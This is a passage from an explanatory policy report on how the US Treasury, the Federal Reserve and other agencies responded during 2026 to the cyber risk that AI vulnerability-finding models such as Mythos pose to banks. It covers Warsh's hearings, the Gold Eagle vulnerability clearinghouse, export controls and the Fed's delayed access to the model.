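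So far, little in this script depends on AI. Fed staff could have written most of it ten years ago, and they might have ended it when the patch arrived. A version that accounted for Mythos would continue past that point. At 4 p.m. the organiser might announce that the attackers have used their model to compare the patch with the old program and write an exploit against every bank still testing the patch. An hour later, they might have used it to find a second flaw. The players would then face questions that are much easier to settle beforehand, such as whether the supplier can use a model of similar ability to search its own code, who can give it access that evening, and whether a bank should stay disconnected even after installing the patch.

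A tabletop exercise can't test whether a bank's backup system works, because no one shuts down any computers. But it can reveal coordination problems, such as two agencies each expecting the other to make the announcement, or the only official with authority to extend Fedwire's hours being on a plane. Whether the Fed then fixes these problems depends on someone being assigned to follow up.

### A hearing about independence

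The Fed's independence and the politics of the nomination dominated the hearing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Kevin Warsh’s Confirmation Hearing Revealed About the Future of the Fed* (2026). Senators mostly wanted to know whether Warsh would stand up to President Trump, who wanted lower interest rates. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called Warsh a "sock puppet". Thom Tillis, a Republican, used his whole turn to explain why he would not vote for any successor to Powell until the Justice Department dropped its criminal investigation of Powell.

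AI came up elsewhere, but FedScoop's other examples concern the economy. John Kennedy doubted that AI was making workers productive enough to justify lower interest rates, and Bernie Moreno talked with Warsh about its effect on jobs.

Warsh promised in his opening remarks that the Fed would "stay in its lane". Congress has made the Fed responsible for supervising banks, and the Council on Foreign Relations treats scrutiny of cyber risk as normal work for a bank regulator, so the promise doesn't necessarily mean leaving hackers to the Treasury. Warsh's complaint was about other subjects. In his written answers, he used almost the same phrase when Warren asked how climate disasters and the withdrawal of insurers might affect banks.

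Warsh also told the senators that he would keep monetary policy "strictly independent" but would work with the administration and Congress on non-monetary matters. In written testimony quoted in American Banker's *Kevin Warsh Federal Reserve Chair confirmation hearing*, he put it more bluntly, writing that Fed officials deserve no "special deference" on bank regulation and supervision of the kind they receive on interest rates. Cybersecurity is a non-monetary matter, so a Fed chair with this view should have no objection in principle to joining the Treasury secretary in a warning to banks, although Warsh did not make the connection himself.

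Warren warned reporters before the hearing that a Fed without independence on bank policy might favour companies linked to the president, whose family's crypto business, World Liberty Financial, had applied for a banking charter. Her argument also applies to security, because examiners have to be able to criticise a bank for slow patching no matter who owns it. When she asked Warsh in writing whether the president or the Treasury secretary should direct the Fed's supervisory decisions, he repeated the distinction from his testimony without answering yes or no.

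Warsh was more specific about payments. He said that all the systems the Fed oversaw needed "substantial reform", and singled out FedNow, its instant-payment service, "which some describe as FedYesterday". He wanted the American system to be the safest and most efficient in the world, so that the country would not lose ground to its adversaries. In his written answers he promised to review how the Fed had carried out FedNow. Warren said the Fed had spent more than $540 million on the programme.

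In the remarks on payments that FedScoop quotes, he came closest to mentioning security when he used the word "safest." Reform could improve security by retiring old software with undiscovered flaws, but it could also add new flaws at a time when banks were already installing an unusual number of patches. FedNow is also separate from Fedwire, the system whose failure would do the most damage.

### More than 200 written questions

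After the hearing, eight Democrats sent Warsh 207 numbered questions, 127 of them from Warren. They asked about his investments, the 2020 election, the war with Iran and the Fed's art collection. None mentioned Mythos, cyberattacks or the April meeting.

Their questions about AI were again mostly economic. Warren asked about the debt financing new data centres, and about banks using algorithms to hide risks or discriminate among borrowers. Lisa Blunt Rochester asked how the Fed would measure productivity gains. Warner said Warsh had told him privately that AI's economic impact would be the most significant challenge facing the Fed in coming years, and asked how the Fed should identify and monitor the risks. Warsh wrote that he looked forward to working with colleagues to make sure the Fed was "prepared for the challenges and opportunities arising from new technologies".

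Warsh's written answer is hardly more specific than what he told Ricketts, even though he had no 20-second limit. Nominees often write cautiously, and he replied similarly on most subjects. Still, the answer makes it less likely that only a lack of time kept him from describing a plan.

Warren asked whether Warsh supported a plan by Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, to cut about 30% of the staff in the division that supervises banks. This had more practical bearing on cyber risk than any of her questions about AI. Warsh answered that he believed in reforms to improve competition among banks and looked forward to working with Bowman, but he didn't address the cut. A smaller staff could perhaps do the same work by concentrating on the most serious risks, but Ricketts was asking for more planning and rehearsal, which would need staff.

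Ricketts may have followed up in writing, but written questions from the committee's Republicans don't appear to be public. Warren raised Mythos in a letter six weeks later, but she addressed it to Bessent.

The eight Democrats wrote to Warsh on 28 April that many of his replies were not "clear or complete", and asked him to answer again by 9:30 the next morning, before the committee voted (Warren, Reed and colleagues, 2026). *Ahead of Committee Vote, Banking Democrats Press Fed Nominee Kevin Warsh* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) lists complaints about his loyalty to Trump, his finances, the investigations of Fed officials and his record in the 2008 crisis, but none about cybersecurity.

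The committee voted on Warsh's nomination on 29 April, the day of Powell's last press conference as Fed chair. By then prosecutors had closed their investigation of Powell, which removed the objection Tillis had raised at the hearing. Warsh took office in May. At his first appearance before the committee as Fed chair, he said he didn't want to "sound complacent" and that banks needed to know how others might use AI against them, according to the business news site CFO Dive.

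## What the Treasury and the Fed did after the warning

By the time Warsh took over the Fed in May, the Treasury was doing most of the visible work on AI and bank security. Within about a week of the April meeting, it had asked for access to Mythos to look for vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic’s Mythos model*. Bessent had ended the department's use of Anthropic's products six weeks before, and the administration was still fighting the company in court. He had little to gain politically by asking it for help, so the request is fairly good evidence that he believed the warning he had given the banks. It is unclear whether Anthropic agreed to provide access.

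The Treasury also held four roundtables on AI in finance between March and May, one of them on cybersecurity and risk management, according to the department's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026). They were part of a campaign to promote AI that was under way before Anthropic announced Mythos. Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for the council of financial regulators, said afterwards that a reluctance to innovate could itself become a risk to financial stability. Her remark fits the reported advice to use Mythos for defence, but it was part of that earlier campaign.

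On 3 June Bessent told the Senate Finance Committee that he had connected with "all the large language model labs" and had convened their executives and the leaders of the largest banks. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) gives no dates for these contacts. He could have been referring to the April phone call with technology executives and the meeting about four days later, so his statement doesn't establish that he met the bank chiefs again. He also said banks had the strongest cybersecurity departments and that other industries could learn from them.

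Senator Elizabeth Warren was much more critical in her letter to Bessent that day, which the Senate Banking Committee published. She wrote that he and the bank regulators had "merely convened a meeting" and asked for access to Mythos, while continuing to weaken bank supervision. Her best example was the rule limiting examiners' formal criticisms, which the OCC and FDIC had proposed in October 2025. Under it, examiners could act against an unsafe practice only if serious financial harm to the bank was "likely", not just possible. Warren argued that likely harm would be hard to show for a flaw that nobody had yet exploited.

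That objection is reasonable, because a zero-day in a bank's software may do no harm for years and then suddenly do a great deal. But the proposal acknowledged that poor cybersecurity could count as an unsafe practice, and the agencies wrote it six months before Mythos. They didn't withdraw it after the warning, which suggests that the warning didn't change their general approach to supervision. They may still have taken the danger seriously and believed that examiners would do better with fewer, more serious complaints to pursue.

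### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It gave Bessent 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the national cyber director and the heads of the relevant defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies. The clearinghouse would keep organisations from scanning the same software twice, confirm the flaws they found, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. The order also set up voluntary testing of advanced models before release and ruled out mandatory licensing, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

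Bessent had helped shape the order, as Mueller reported in June, and had spent the months since the bank meeting moving the administration away from a hands-off policy on AI. This is the closest reported link between the April warning and a lasting change in policy. But the idea of a clearinghouse predated the meeting. Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne pointed out that it mirrored a recommendation in the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan for a centre where companies could share information about AI threats. The concerns behind the April meeting probably explain the timing, and why the Treasury got the job, better than they explain the idea itself.

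The choice of the Treasury surprised some security specialists. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, already coordinated the repair of software flaws. When Representative Michael McCaul asked why CISA wasn't in charge, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin replied that the biggest threats from AI involved financial gain and that Bessent was "very capable". Mullin's point about financial gain applies better to theft than to flaws in hospital or power-station software, which the clearinghouse was also supposed to handle.

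At the 3 June hearing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, objected that the order only invited companies to take part. "The idea that we're going to have only a voluntary regime," he said, would put the banking system and national security at risk. He called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Bessent replied that the only change from the earlier draft was to cut the deadline for the clearinghouse from 90 days to 30, and that the order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety". Warner maintained that the draft he had seen was not strictly voluntary.

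They may have seen different drafts. Warner's objection is stronger for software companies than for banks, because examiners can already press a bank to patch faster, but no bank regulator can order the maker of a web browser or the volunteers behind an open-source program to repair a flaw. The order leaves that gap open. A legal duty to report every flaw might not have closed it either, since maintainers were already receiving more reports than they could handle. A duty to repair the most dangerous flaws by a deadline would have gone further, but Bessent did not address in his answer whether one was needed.

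### From a discovered flaw to a patch

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline. Mueller had reported that talks about export controls on Anthropic's models might delay the order, but nobody has confirmed that they did. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run Gold Eagle with companies that operate critical infrastructure and groups that maintain open-source software, none of which the announcement named. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Anthropic was expected to join. If it did, it would be working alongside the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk.

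When Gold Eagle launched, the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day, how sensitive data would be protected, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. CISA and the Treasury had answered the last question by August, when they released a working tool. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes the tool as an addition to VINCE, the online system CISA already used to connect people who found flaws with the companies that had to fix them.

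Suppose a bank uses an AI model to scan loan application software it bought, and finds that a stranger can read other people's files. If the bank reports the flaw to Gold Eagle, the report should take roughly this route.

| Stage | What happens | Who sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The bank describes the flaw, anonymously or under its own name | The bank |
| Triage | Gold Eagle checks whether the flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it | The government |
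| Disclosure case | If the report meets CISA's standards, a case opens in VINCE, where the supplier can discuss it with the bank | CISA and the supplier |
| Repair | The supplier writes and tests a patch | The supplier |
| Publication | The flaw and the suggested remedy appear on VINCE | CISA and the supplier |
| Installation | Every bank that uses the program tests and installs the patch | Each bank |

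Published descriptions differ slightly about the first two stages. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) describes reports entering through VINCE and passing to Gold Eagle for triage. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), treats Gold Eagle as the route for flaws found with AI and quotes CISA as telling everyone else to keep using VINCE. CISA later planned to launch a replacement for VINCE, VINCE-NT, on 17 September and require it for all reports after 17 November, according to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* (2026).

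Triage is the stage Gold Eagle can shorten most. If forty banks scan the loan program and find the same flaw, the supplier should get one confirmed report, which would help a small company or a volunteer considerably. Officials could also tell the supplier that this flaw matters more than the other thirty in the queue. But the supplier still has to write the patch and the banks have to install it, and Gold Eagle can't order either to hurry. Publishing the flaw also makes it an n-day, so quick disclosure could hurt banks that patch slowly.

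The three agencies have not published figures on Gold Eagle's results. In July the White House announced that the scheme had already begun receiving reports of flaws, ranking them and coordinating checks. An official quoted in GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* wanted all the work of analysing flaws and deciding what to patch done "at machine speed". Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but agreed that the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

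The experts' view seems right so far. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in early November, nearly four months after the launch, and better triage does not fix them. The backlog might have been larger without Gold Eagle, but there is no way to tell unless the agencies publish how many duplicates they have removed or how long a repair now takes. CISA also has fewer people to do the work. According to Warren, the administration cut its workforce by almost a third in 2025.

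### Why a bank might keep a flaw to itself

Two days after the launch, a cybersecurity lawyer warned that giving vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). In the loan program example, the bank's report would be dated evidence that it knew strangers could read its customers' files. If thieves use the flaw before the supplier releases a patch, customers' lawyers will ask why the bank didn't switch the program off. An examiner could ask the same thing even before a theft.

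The bank would know about the flaw whether or not it reported it, and its own scan results could be just as damaging in court as a report to the government. The report would, however, create a second copy that the bank doesn't control. Reporting promptly could also help the bank show that it had acted responsibly, whereas staying silent would look much worse if the scan came out later. Reporting is probably the safer choice for a bank that has already found a serious flaw, so the legal risk may do more to discourage banks from looking for flaws than from reporting them.

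The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces the risk by protecting companies from liability for sharing certain information about cyber threats and defences, keeping the information confidential and limiting its use by regulators. But lawyers at Wiley Rein advised companies in September to check whether the law covered what they planned to share through Gold Eagle, and warned that the law was due to expire on 30 September. They expected wide support in Congress for renewing it. If Congress let it lapse, banks would have to rely on whatever terms the government offered for taking part.

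A bank could also report anonymously, but the supplier would then find it harder to ask how the flaw showed up or whether a trial patch had worked. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* warns that anonymity limits how much a reporter can take part in discussing a case.

Although participation is voluntary, banks should expect their regulators to take an interest in whether they use the clearinghouse's information, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). A bank might then be criticized for ignoring the scheme or sued over what it reported. This partly supports Warner's objection, because a voluntary scheme works only if companies think it is safe to join. Making it compulsory wouldn't remove the legal risk by itself, because Congress would also have to decide who may use the reports and for what.

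### Bessent in the autumn

Bessent testified to the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September. *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026) reports that both Democrats and Republicans expressed anxieties about AI. AI had been a minor subject at Warsh's hearing in April, but it dominated this one. The April meeting explains only a little of that change, which also reflects a summer of new models and incidents and Bessent's larger role.

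Bessent's next prominent message about banks came in November, after outages at JPMorgan and several other large banks, when he went on television and compared patches to vaccines. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave interviews the same day and was more open about the underlying problem. He said companies and the government should be "transparent with the American people" about having dated systems that needed upgrading (Phillips, 2026, *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*). JPMorgan had disclosed that attackers had targeted some of its outside suppliers, but said this was unrelated to the outage.

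These were public statements to customers. No report has emerged of a second meeting like April's, where Bessent and Powell warned bank chiefs in person about a particular model. Treasury staff may well have briefed banks privately, as they routinely do, but such briefings seldom make the news.

On 24 November the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, announced that someone had gained unauthorised access to a limited part of its systems. FinCEN took some systems offline and extended deadlines for the banks affected. Investigators had found no evidence that the intruder reached the main database of bank reports (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*). Nothing made public connects the intrusion with AI. Hackers had also broken into Treasury systems in 2024 and 2025, before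 Mythos existed, so the incident is weak evidence of how the department responded to the April warning, though it does show that the department was right to want to find flaws in its own systems.

### Bowman's speech and the Fed's supervision

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has said more in public about the meeting than Powell has. In *Anthropic's Mythos*, Kutler and Weldon (2026) quote a speech of hers that they date to 1 May. It is either the speech in which she first confirmed the meeting, in late April, or a repeat of it. She called such discussions "extremely beneficial to ensuring the protection of the banking system". She said Mythos made it faster to find flaws, which would help both banks searching their own systems and anyone who wanted to attack them.

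She was less definite about what the Fed would do. She said it would "continue to consider effective supervisory approaches" for Mythos and the models that followed, and refine its approach to cybersecurity. Three weeks into a new problem, a regulator probably could not have promised much more. The speech shows that the Fed saw the meeting as part of its supervision of banks, and that Powell had done more than attend an event of Bessent's.

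The results of that consideration are hard to find. The Fed does not appear to have issued guidance specifically about AI models that find and exploit flaws. The July statement it issued with the other bank agencies, on how examiners handle sensitive material, addressed the related danger of thieves stealing banks' secrets from regulators. In November the OCC, which is part of the Treasury and not the Fed, published a framework for supervising banks' use of AI.

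Much of the Fed's supervision is confidential. Its examiners could have asked each of the seven banks in May how quickly it was patching its software, and the public would not know. So the lack of published guidance is better evidence of the Fed's rulemaking priorities than of what its examiners did. The lack of guidance matters most to smaller banks, which have less contact with Fed staff and depend more on written advice.

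Bowman returned to the subject on 1 December, when Representative Pete Sessions asked four financial regulators whether their own systems were safe. She replied that the Fed was "vigilant" and worked "very closely" with the industry to understand how banks were using AI models to find and patch flaws. She said it also spent a lot of time with banks and other agencies to keep up with the latest threats and defences. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* compared her comments to Warsh's in April. They were about as general, although the Fed might have had more to report after seven months. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, used the FinCEN breach to argue that the administration's regulators were not taking cyber threats seriously enough.

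### More than three months without Mythos

On 15 July, 99 days after Powell helped warn the banks about Mythos, Warsh told the Senate Banking Committee, in answer to Senator Jack Reed, that the Fed still couldn't use it. CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026, reposted by ChinaTechNews) drew attention to this a week later. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," Warsh said. He had been asking authorities across the government for a range of new models so that the Fed and other institutions could protect themselves.

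The gap is surprising because Anthropic had greatly expanded Project Glasswing in June. Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum Group, told CNBC he would have expected the Fed to be "front and center". Kutler and Weldon report that Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey said at the end of May that British banks had not yet worked out how to get access either.

Export controls caused part of the delay. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was an updated version of the model the bankers had discussed, and Fable 5 was a more restricted version for wider release. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both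 models on 30 June, subject to conditions, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

The controls could have kept Mythos from the Fed for a few weeks at most, since 54 of the 99 days came before June and 15 came after it. The order applied only to Anthropic's two newer models, so it may not have affected the original Mythos Preview, unless Anthropic had already moved its users to the newer version. The controls might have had an indirect effect if Anthropic or the Fed stopped working on an agreement while the rules were uncertain, but that would not explain why the Fed lacked access in April and May.

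The dispute between Anthropic and the administration is another possible cause. The Pentagon's designation of the company did not cover the Fed, which is independent of the president's departments, but Fed officials may have been wary of signing up with a company that the White House was trying to shut out of government. Warsh's answer suggests that he thought other parts of the government had a say, though he didn't name them. Anthropic didn't immediately respond to CNBC, and the Fed declined to comment.

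CNBC wrote that the lack of access to Mythos left the Fed vulnerable while other institutions were patching. This is partly true. The Fed could install the patches that Microsoft and others released for flaws found with Mythos, and it could search for flaws with other tools, perhaps including OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5. But nobody outside the Fed could search the software it had written for itself. If the banks' fears about Fedwire were part of what worried Bessent, giving Mythos to the people who ran Fedwire would have been one of the most useful things the government could do with it in April.

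It is still unclear whether the Fed got Mythos. On 21 July CNBC could not establish whether it had, and Bowman's reported remarks in December were about how banks used AI models and did not name any that the Fed used. The question mattered less by December than in the summer because stronger models had arrived. The three months are still a poor record for one of the two agencies that gave the warning, although the Fed may not have been able to do much about it.

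### Warsh's record as chair

Warsh's July testimony suggests that he partly met the standard he set in April, when he said the central bank needed to be "on the front end" of AI's risks. He had pressed other officials for access to Mythos, and he told Reed that he wouldn't want to "just isolate Mythos", since other models would spread, and that the Fed had to do all it could to patch its own vulnerabilities. This was more concrete than his answer at his confirmation hearing. He had been chair for only about two of the three months in question.

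Cybersecurity took up little of Warsh's two days in Congress on 14 and 15 July. He said more than a dozen times that inflation was too high, according to The Business Times' *As Fed Chair Warsh sticks to policy silence, colleagues voice their views* (2026). He had set up five task forces of outside experts to recommend changes to how the Fed makes monetary policy, and wanted their advice by December.

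One of Warsh's panels deals with AI. *Warsh’s US Fed AI task force draws fire over his picks* (Roland, 2026) reported that Senators Tina Smith and Raphael Warnock criticised his choice of its three members. Warsh replied that the panel would only give advice for the Fed's 19 policymakers to consider. Those policymakers set interest rates, so the panel presumably deals mainly with AI's effect on prices and jobs. The panel isn't evidence of the preparation for cyberattacks that Ricketts had asked about.

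On the day he told senators he was still seeking Mythos, Warsh attended a meeting of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the committee of financial regulators that Bessent chairs. The council heard from its AI working group, and a presentation on the financial system included a discussion of cybersecurity, according to the Treasury Department's *READOUT* (2026). The published summary does not mention Mythos, though Warsh could have asked Bessent at the meeting for help getting the model.

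The council also discussed a recent tabletop exercise, the type of exercise Ricketts had wanted the Fed to modernise. But the Treasury ran this one, and it covered geopolitical risk. It may have included a cyberattack, since hostile governments carry out many of them, though the summary doesn't mention one. No public record shows that the Fed has rehearsed an attack by criminals or a foreign state using a model like Mythos. The Fed could have done so quietly, and there are good reasons not to disclose the weaknesses an exercise exposed, but Warsh could still have told the Senate that one had taken place.

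On 16 November, the day customers of several large banks began reporting trouble with their accounts, Fed governor Michael Barr warned of a different danger, that AI agents could speed up a bank run. An agent managing someone's savings might move the money as soon as it detected a sign of trouble. If many agents did so together, a run could unfold in minutes, too fast for the bank or its regulators to respond. Such a run could happen without anyone breaking into a bank's systems, but the agents would also make a successful attack more dangerous, because an outage that once led some people to queue for cash might lead their software to empty their accounts.

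### A new warning about encryption

On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA warned of another way AI could threaten banks. They said American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies found no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted government and industry to upgrade their systems faster. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the administration's term for advanced AI.) The agencies listed financial services among the critical sectors but did not say which types of encryption were affected.

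Banks rely on encryption to keep payment messages private and to prove who sent them. A weakness in a widely used encryption method could be harder to fix than the flaw in the loan program, because a bank may have to replace the method in many systems at once and make sure its partners have done the same. Trump had already signed an order in June to speed up the government's move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

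The December warning concerned new discoveries and did not result from the April meeting. Three agencies issued it, and neither the Treasury nor the Fed was among them. The agencies said they were greatly increasing their contacts with companies in the critical sectors, individually and in groups, which may include briefings for banks. By 5 December there was no public sign that Bessent or Warsh had called bank chiefs together about the warning. Unlike in April, banks of every size could read the government's warning on the day it came out.
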